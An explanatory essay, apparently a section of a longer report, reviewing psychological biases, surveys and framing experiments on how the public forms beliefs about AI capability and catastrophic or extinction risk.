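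The effect this would have on a risk estimate depends on conditional risk. Ana and Ben both gave advanced AI a probability of 0.3, but Ana's conditional risk was 0.01 and Ben's was 0.3. Suppose that a chatbot's failure to count the letters in a word justifies lowering that probability only to 0.28, but human projection leads them both to lower it to 0.15. Ben's estimate of the risk falls from 9.1% to 4.6%, when it should have fallen only to 8.5%. Ana's falls from 0.37% to 0.24%, when it should have fallen only to 0.35%. The same misjudgment of the AI puts Ben's estimate off by about four percentage points and Ana's by about a tenth of a point.

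These experiments measured people's expectations of AI, their trust in it and their use of it, but not their fear of catastrophe. The prediction that people become too relaxed when an AI blunders, or too afraid when one wins a medal, is therefore an inference from the findings that the experiments did not test.

This may not be true, at least of well-informed people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, neither side treated success in mathematics as strong evidence of danger. But the participants were predicting their own reactions, and they had spent weeks on the subject. Someone who sees a headline about a medal may react differently.

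An AI's blunder could also make people more concerned. Parents trusted Dewey less after it made strange mistakes, and a person who distrusts AI may worry more about its use in hospitals or weapons but less that it will outsmart humanity. A survey that measured only general concern about "AI" would combine both reactions and might show no change.

People may misjudge what an AI would choose as well as what it can do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people projected their own choices onto an AI about as strongly as other participants projected theirs onto people. The average predictions were much less accurate for AI than for people. If people also project their choices onto powerful systems, they may assume those systems would share their goals. That would lower their estimate of the risk if such systems were built, whatever they believed about capability.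 The experiment did not test whether projection affects beliefs about powerful systems or their risks.

All the AI systems in the studies by Dreyfuss and Raux, Kelly and colleagues, and Vafa and colleagues date from 2024 or earlier, and some are much older. Kelly and colleagues used language models that were already weak by the standards of early 2023. The participants also had less experience with AI than most people probably have now. Only 24% of those who predicted ChatGPT's performance in mathematics had ever used AI. Regular users may have learned that a chatbot can write good code and still make silly mistakes, although Kelly and colleagues' participants were slow to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses even when they were shown scores.

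A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether seeing AI succeed or fail changes how much people worry about catastrophe. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a current model's real success on a hard task, its real failure on an easy one, or neither. They would then ask everyone how likely AI is to reach a stated capability, how likely a catastrophe would be if it did, and how worried they are. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

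## Why people accept some claims about AI and resist others

A reader may accept a newspaper report that AI has solved an old mathematical problem but resist a report that AI could kill everyone. Mathematicians can check the proof, but nobody can fully check a prediction of extinction until it is too late. The prediction also requires more assumptions, about what goals the AI will have, whether people can correct it and how much power it will have.

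A company may gain from reports that its AI has solved a problem in number theory and from reports that it could kill everyone, since both make its product sound powerful. But a reader who believes the first claim can carry on as before, while one who believes the second has a reason to worry and to support laws that may be expensive. Claims about ability can be just as unwelcome to some people. A translator who accepts that AI translates as well as people do may have to look for another career.

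### Good reasons for doubt

Evidence strong enough to establish an ordinary claim may not be enough to establish an extraordinary one. Suppose a reader gives the mathematical claim a 50% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance, then sees evidence for each with a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability of the mathematical claim rises to 95%, but the probability of extinction rises only to 2%. The reader now believes only one of the claims, despite treating the evidence for both in the same way. A low prior doesn't justify ignoring the evidence, though, because this reader should now think extinction about 20 times as likely as before.

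A second good reason for doubt is that the source has something to gain. Suppose a reader thinks a company's new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The company would probably warn about a dangerous model, but it might also warn about a harmless one to attract attention or protect itself from blame. The table compares the warning with other evidence, using invented figures.

| Evidence | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is harmless | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
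|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company issues a warning | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| The company issues no warning | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 5% |
| The company withdraws the model at a heavy loss | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |
| Independent testers report a danger | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |

The reader is right to ignore the company's warning almost completely. But a reader who thinks "they would say that" and becomes less worried is mistaken, unless companies are more likely to warn about harmless models than about dangerous ones. The same reasoning applies to a company's boasts about what its AI can do, except that outsiders can often test those for themselves.

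Long arguments also deserve some suspicion. Koçak and colleagues counted the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast drew about AI, and found that the typical argument had five. If a listener thinks each of five independent premises is 80% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 33%, and a sixth would lower it to 26%. About three-quarters of the conclusions also relied on at least one unstated premise, which makes them harder to check.

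This arithmetic can make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because premises may support one another and more than one argument may lead to the same conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 33% chance of being sound, there is a 55% chance that at least one is. Reassuring arguments also depend on premises. Pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47, so a listener who only distrusted long arguments would have had little reason to prefer the optimists. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate, who distrusted theories with many steps, could reply that they needed no long argument because they expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has.

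### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have proposed several biases that could also affect what people believe about AI. Most of the founding experiments were about other subjects.

One such bias is a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help.

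*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that society may be making this mistake about AI. It describes a trend in which capabilities double every seven months, or more than triple each year. Someone who expected the first year's absolute gain to repeat every year would predict a 12-fold increase over five years, but the increase would be 380-fold if the doubling continued.

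But a low forecast is a mistake only if growth stays exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. On their curve, growth had already passed its fastest point. They meant this to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to serve as a forecast of their own. METR's later results are hard to reconcile with a slowdown that had already begun. In May 2026, it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. That was three times its January figure for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

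Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU tests. Progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts did even worse, although in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament they were less surprised than the forecasters.

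These contests do not show that people misjudge exponential growth in AI, because forecasts can be too low for other reasons. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, the best language models improved from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, but by 2026 a model had scored 98%. Someone who understood exponential growth perfectly could still have failed to predict that jump from the first four years of scores. A direct test would ask people to continue a series of AI scores, tell only some of them that the series was about AI, and compare the two groups' answers.

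### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. People's ratings closely followed how much dread a hazard inspired and how likely an accident was to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on nearly every trait people disliked. People saw its risks as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and catastrophic. They found X-rays much less frightening, even though X-rays also involve radiation.

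An AI takeover would have all of those features too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies Slovic's approach to AI, and *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies it to self-driving cars. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters think large-scale AI risks are more likely than experts do. But that difference could have many causes, such as how much each group knows or whom it trusts.

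Superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 among people's worries in Clearer Thinking's survey, but it should have ranked near the top if dread alone determined concern. People may have to find a scenario plausible before they can dread it. If so, dread would increase fear among people who already find the scenario plausible, but it wouldn't persuade anyone else.

### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

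Useful technologies are often risky, since people have little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that doesn't benefit them. Yet people who see more benefit in a technology usually see less risk in it. Finucane and her colleagues attribute this to the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by how much they like it.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the explanation. In the first, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. Half had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for anything but a gut feeling. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for those with no time limit. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the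 limit and slightly positive without it.

In the second experiment, American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After students read a text saying that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not mention benefits.

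Only half of the attempts to change a rating succeeded. When one did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

The evidence for AI comes from Brauner and colleagues' German survey, in which perceived risk and perceived benefit were negatively correlated. The survey did not vary how much respondents liked AI, so it cannot show that liking caused the correlation. If it did, some good news about AI's abilities would make people less afraid. A reader who learns that AI has discovered a new antibiotic may like AI more and then think it less likely to cause a catastrophe, even though the skills involved could also help someone design a pathogen.

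People who like AI may also be too quick to believe in its apparent abilities. Lee (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, showed 238 people fictitious predictions about their behaviour that supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology. Those with positive attitudes to AI thought the AI predictions were more valid and useful. So did those with paranormal beliefs, and people who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. Lee found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were less likely to believe the predictions.

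### Hoping that bad news is wrong

*Desirability bias*, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true, could make people resist the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. The participants then saw how common each misfortune was and gave a new estimate. They changed their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

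Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this asymmetry was a statistical artefact. A non-smoker might think that 10% of people get lung cancer but put their own risk at 5%. If they learn that the true average is 8%, they have no reason to raise their estimate, because the disease is less common than they thought. But the experimenters would count 8% as bad news because it is more than 5%, and would treat the unchanged estimate as bias. Shah and colleagues found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry still appeared in three further tests, and the dispute is not settled.

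Evidence of wishful thinking about AI is limited and does not concern catastrophe. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) thought people they knew well were much less likely than Americans in general to use chatbots to write messages. They may have preferred to believe that their friends' messages were sincere, but they may also have known their friends' habits, in which case their answers were not wishful.

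Hopes may matter more when two explanations fit the evidence about equally well. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), which is not about AI, compares people who average over competing explanations with people who pick whichever seems to fit best. It predicts that when wishful thinking makes people in the second group switch explanations, their beliefs will change more than the first group's would with the same amount of wishful thinking.

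METR's data can illustrate this. Suppose that exponential growth would give AI an 80% chance of reaching some ability by 2030 and an S-shaped curve would give it a 20% chance. Someone who thinks the exponential curve is 51% likely to be right and the S-shaped curve 49% likely, and who averages the two forecasts using those weights, arrives at 51%. If a little wishful thinking reverses the weights, the answer becomes 49%. The same reversal takes someone who uses only the likelier curve from 80% to 20%. It is unknown whether people reason this way about AI. People also hope for different answers, and someone who has warned about AI for years might be reluctant to find out that the warnings were wrong.

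### Distant dangers

People think about distant events more abstractly than about near ones. In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that students thought more about how they would do something if they imagined doing it the next day, and more about why if they imagined doing it a year later. Many psychologists have since suggested that a danger feels less urgent if it seems far in the future or likely to affect other people.

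The closest evidence on AI comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, their three online experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about immediate problems, such as job losses and discrimination, than about scenarios in which AI threatens humanity. They remained concerned about the immediate problems even after reading dramatic warnings.

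Psychological distance predicts this, but job losses also seem more likely than extinction and are easier to imagine. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would have to describe the same catastrophe with different dates. Distance is also an odd explanation for the views of people who think powerful AI is close. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 polling, the median American expected superintelligence within five years.

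### Threats to human uniqueness

Some people may resist AI because it seems to make humans less special. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed participants a video of various robots. They told some participants that the robots could ignore human commands, and others that the robots only followed commands. Participants who believed the robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to jobs, safety and resources, and to human identity. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

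A robot that can ignore commands is harder to stop, so fearing it more is not necessarily a bias. The stronger evidence of a bias is that autonomous robots also seemed to threaten human identity. In two studies reported in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten tested whether robots that look too much like people threaten the sense that humans are distinct. Later researchers credit such work with showing that perceived similarity makes robots seem more threatening. That reaction comes closer to a bias, because how human a robot looks is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

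These studies do not show that a threat to human uniqueness changes estimates of catastrophic risk. They used robots with bodies, and a language model that writes software may not provoke the same reaction. The threat could make people more afraid of AI, or it could make them deny that AI has done anything intelligent, which would probably make them worry less about catastrophe.

### Fiction and memorable examples

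People can fear a risk too much as well as too little. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which they called availability. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 participants chose the first for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

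Stories about murderous machines are easy to remember. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1920, ended with artificial workers wiping out humanity. Seeing a dozen films with this plot may make people think that outcome is more likely, although films are not evidence about real AI.

The survey evidence gives little sign that films have had a large effect. Rethink Priorities asked British adults to write down the most likely causes of extinction, and estimated that only 9% of the public would name AI. If films had made AI the first catastrophe that came to mind, more people should have named it unprompted.

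Fiction could even make people less afraid. Field suggests that AI experts may dismiss safety research partly because public debate presents it in cartoonish forms like *The Terminator*. People who know about the danger only from films may dismiss it as fiction. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to watch such a film, then ask everyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe and say how worried they are.

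### Why people rejected the 2023 statement on extinction

Researchers can also ask people why they reject a claim. In a national survey, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second survey, in which Rethink Priorities put the statement to 1,101 new American respondents and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories, and a second reviewed the results. An explanation could fall into several categories or none.

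| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Doubts about what AI can do were not the main reason. At most 27% gave any of the three reasons most closely related to capability (that AI is not a threat yet, is not capable of harm or has no body). The share who doubted AI's capabilities could be higher, because some of those who simply denied that AI would cause extinction may have thought it too weak to do so.

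The most common objection was about priority, and it may reflect people's views of the statement more than their views of AI. Many respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and others thought climate change was more urgent. Some of them could still support measures to make AI safer. In separate polling, Rethink Priorities found that only 13% of people gave extinction from AI a probability of zero, and the median answer was 15%. Many who reject the statement therefore probably think extinction is possible.

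People who said AI was not yet a threat often treated this as a complete argument against worrying. One mentioned that Siri could not even take dictation reliably. The argument works only if AI will stay weak for a long time, or if people can respond quickly once it becomes strong. Respondents may have believed both without writing them down.

Only 8.8% said they disagreed because AI has benefits, which is an odd reason to reject a claim about extinction unless those benefits make extinction less likely. Some did think that AI could help humanity survive. Others disliked the pessimism and thought that people should embrace the technology. Their answers look like the affect heuristic, although a sentence or two from each person is not enough to be sure.

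People may also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice. Rethink Priorities warns that its respondents' explanations may also be rationalisations. Someone who dislikes talk of doom might say climate change is more urgent, and would find another objection if that one were answered.

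The percentages are also rough. The respondents came from an online panel, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the results to match the population. Half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, and age seems to matter, since 43% of this younger half said other problems were more important, compared with 28% of the older half.

### Peers and messengers

Most people cannot judge technical arguments about AI, so they must decide whom to believe. Other people's opinions can sway someone even when the right answer is visible. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several people working for Asch all give the same wrong answer. The participants agreed with the wrong answer about a third of the time.

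Following other people is often sensible when a question is hard. If ten well-informed friends examine the evidence separately and all become worried, that is a good reason to worry more, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the podcast itself if they all heard the same one.

A messenger who persuades one group may have no effect on another. Sceptics in the 2023 debate, for example, expected to ignore it if safety researchers changed their minds.

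When Rethink Priorities published its study on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader suspected that the main question for many people is whether "people like me" are concerned about AI. The reader thought that other groups might find the warnings less convincing because most of the people giving them are "nerdy white men". David Moss, who wrote the study, replied that the organisation's surveys suggested the opposite, with women more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulating it or pausing its development.

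The messenger could still have an effect. If women are already more worried than men because they are more cautious about AI, warnings from other women could worry them further. Sex may also matter less than politics. Another reader thought that leaving climate change out of the 2023 statement had made it seem right-wing, while a third thought including it would have annoyed people on both the left and the right. Moss pointed out that an experiment on messengers would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same warning and randomly vary who appears to have written it.

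## Experiments on wording and messages

The experiment Moss had in mind would keep a warning the same and change only who appears to have written it. Researchers have run similar experiments on other features of questions and messages, such as the answer format, the name of the technology, the date of a forecast and the kind of harm.

Some of these experiments test for a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by the wording of a question or message when the underlying facts stay the same. If people answer differently when asked for odds instead of a percentage, that is a framing effect, because the new wording gives them no new information. But a headline about AI escaping human control may also tell readers something they didn't know, so if they then report more fear, they may just be responding to that information.

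### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the full results of its 2022 tournament and a separate survey of 912 college graduates. The median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause it. Both answers were between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

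In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
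|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Taken literally, the second set of answers means AI is 100 times less likely to wipe out humanity than lightning is to kill a given person. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270. A government could justify enormous spending on prevention with the first figure but very little with the second.

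The survey doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe, because the institute changed both the format and the examples. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers, since 1 in 30 million has to be written as 0.0000033%. The examples may also have lowered the answers, as both medians were close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. One reader of the announcement suggested an experiment that would separate the two explanations, in which some people see tiny probabilities written as percentages and others see everyday odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

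Very small probabilities are hard to measure in any format. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute said that people usually treat such probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to consider the possibility. If so, asking people about extinction may inflate their estimates of how likely it is.

An employee of the institute expected the format to matter less to the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it on either group. Even a much smaller effect would matter, since a thousandfold reduction would have lowered the AI experts' estimate from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

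By comparison, the sceptics and worried participants in the 2023 debate differed by a factor of about 170. Differences between estimates from surveys with different formats may therefore reflect the formats more than the people. Comparisons within a single survey could still be sound if the people who give the highest percentages also give the highest odds, but the published medians don't show whether they do.

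### Three scenarios for 2030

The expert panel the institute launched in 2025 led to a dispute over how to ask about capability. Panel members read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The institute offered no scenario with less progress.

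A critic objected that even the slowest scenario in the question assumed a great deal of progress, so an expert who thought AI would stall had to choose "slow", as did one who expected the robots it described. One of the report's authors replied that the institute had asked which scenario matched *best*, so "slow" included anything slower, and that panel members were sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Experts who disagree that much about existing AI could choose the same scenario for very different reasons.

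The critic also questioned what the answers measured. The institute had asked members to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as its probability. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives that scenario no chance of winning a majority. Someone else may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

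Nobody had randomly given other experts a different version of the question, so the size of any framing effect is unknown. The author said the institute was testing framing within the panel. If the scenarios did raise capability forecasts, they could also distort the apparent link between those forecasts and concern. Some experts would seem to expect very capable AI without fearing it, even though they had only chosen the lowest option available.

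### Different names for the technology

In the Centre for the Governance of AI's poll, researchers randomly gave each of the 2,000 Americans one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten applications used it. The term made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, but not for social robots that interact with people. On average, those who saw "automation" chose about one more application than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" chose about half an application fewer.

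Some answers were careless. A few people given the term "robotics" did not choose industrial robots, and those who rushed through the survey were more likely to leave out such obvious examples.

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The wording made no significant difference, but there was little room for one, since 82% of Americans agreed when they read "AI and robots". The choice of term changed what people thought the technology included, but the poll does not show whether it changed their fear of catastrophe.

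The poll also came close to varying capability itself. The same respondents rated their support for developing AI and for developing high-level machine intelligence, which is far more capable. On a five-point scale, average support was 0.24 points lower for high-level machine intelligence. People who supported one tended to support the other (correlation 0.61). Describing the more capable system therefore made people slightly less supportive, but their general attitude to AI mattered more. Lower support does not necessarily mean more fear, and people who answer two similar questions in one survey may try to be consistent.

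### Forecasts with different dates

If people worry more about AI when they expect it sooner, a forecast with an earlier date should increase their worry. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast.

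Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job losses, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. Reading that AI would take jobs seems to have affected concern more than the predicted date did.

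UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, a news article about the study, says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. It also reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully shift people's expectations of when job losses would occur, which changes how to read the experiment.

The effect of such a message on worry is roughly the number of years by which it shifts the expected date, multiplied by the effect of each year on worry. Suppose that expecting job losses a year sooner adds 0.05 points to worry on a five-point scale. A message that brings the expected date forward by 20 years would then add a full point, while one that brings it forward by six months would add only 0.025 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Menon and Zhang's result therefore shows that a short text with an early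 date has little effect on worry, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a real change in someone's timeline.

The earliest forecast may also have been the hardest to believe, since 2026 was less than two years away. A near date makes a warning more urgent to readers who accept it, but fewer readers may accept it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI had already found something similar. It asked Americans whether automation would create or destroy jobs. Each version of the question, assigned at random, specified a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. Answers did not differ significantly between the versions, and about a quarter of respondents said they didn't know. Both experiments were about jobs, and people may react differently to the date of a catastrophe that could kill them.

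### Headlines about extinction and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) varied the kind of harm participants read about. They ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, an online panel, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential threats, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what each group read would differ in content but not in tone.

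The existential headlines made people more inclined to say that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one point and nobody else changing their answer. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the average rose by 0.31 points, but this rise could have been due to chance, after adjusting for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi had run.

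Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. They describe this as a measure of AI's perceived capability, but it does not measure a capability belief in the usual sense, because someone could give a higher answer after deciding either that AI is more powerful than they thought or that companies are less careful. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. None of these questions measures how worried people are.

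The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people slightly more inclined to say that AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In the third, which had more participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference consistent with no effect.

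Ratings are an imperfect test of distraction because a person can rate every danger nine out of ten. Critics of extinction warnings mostly worry about limited resources such as newspaper space, research money and legislators' time. The experiments show that readers can take on a new fear without giving up an old one, but not whether a government that holds a summit on superintelligence does less about biased software.

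### Choosing between messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each, so they could not rate every message highly. A message scored zero if people chose it equally often as most and least compelling.

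The theme of jobs ranked first and children second, and the three messages about children did almost equally well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was last or second-last in most groups of respondents, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Weapons of mass destruction can also kill people on a catastrophic scale, so an aversion to catastrophe doesn't fully explain the result. People may respond better to a danger they already know about. Trippenbach and colleagues think global security concerns at the time of the test probably raised the score. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly written one also makes a large difference. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero.

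Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can only rank the messages against one another. Some theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had made people more worried or none had. They had no control group and did not ask what people believed about AI before or after. A message about extinction could raise readers' estimates of the risk, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines apparently did, even if the same readers would choose a message about children over it.

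It is also uncertain whether the winning messages would make people act. The aim was to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only chose between messages. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak result for extinction mainly to people's reluctance to think about death, but also to their poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of comparable personal experience. The test does not distinguish between these explanations. Respondents may instead have found the messages about extinction less believable, or thought that a petition would do more for children than for the survival of humanity.

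### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports results from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which gave people more time to hear an argument than a headline does. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

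About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a small shift in answers can move the median by a whole range. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times.

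| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.)

People who knew less changed their minds more. This is what Bayes' rule would predict if the others already knew the arguments, and it fits Field's results with AI experts. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have felt they had known very little before.

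The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The newcomers may have known little about the arguments, but their initial risk estimates were similar to the rest of the audience's, and they were not a random sample of people who know little about the subject. The same talk could have less effect on a sceptical audience, or more, since sceptics have more room to raise their estimates.

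The study also had no comparison group. Hardly any outside news could have reached the audience within an hour, but people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the results overstate the talk's effect.

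The survey cannot show why estimates rose. The talk covered both what superintelligence could do and why people might fail to control it, and Kestin and Soares did not ask about them separately. Someone whose estimate went from 50% to 70% may have changed their mind about P(K), P(C|K) or both.

Arguments for AI risk may have less effect when people also read counterarguments. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. Those who read both arguments and counterarguments lowered their estimates of existential risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, people were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was 1.3%. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimate and how much they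 changed it.

### Which answers moved

These studies measured different things, so a null result in one does not contradict an effect in another.

| Study | What differed | What moved | What did not clearly move |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | Date of job losses | Worry about unemployment, after any forecast | Worry by date; policy views |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Kind of harm in headlines | Belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe | Ratings of present harms |
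| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme of the message | Choice of the most compelling message | Not measured |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Before or after a talk | Probability, confidence and strength of agreement on priority | Share agreeing on priority (93% to 96%) |

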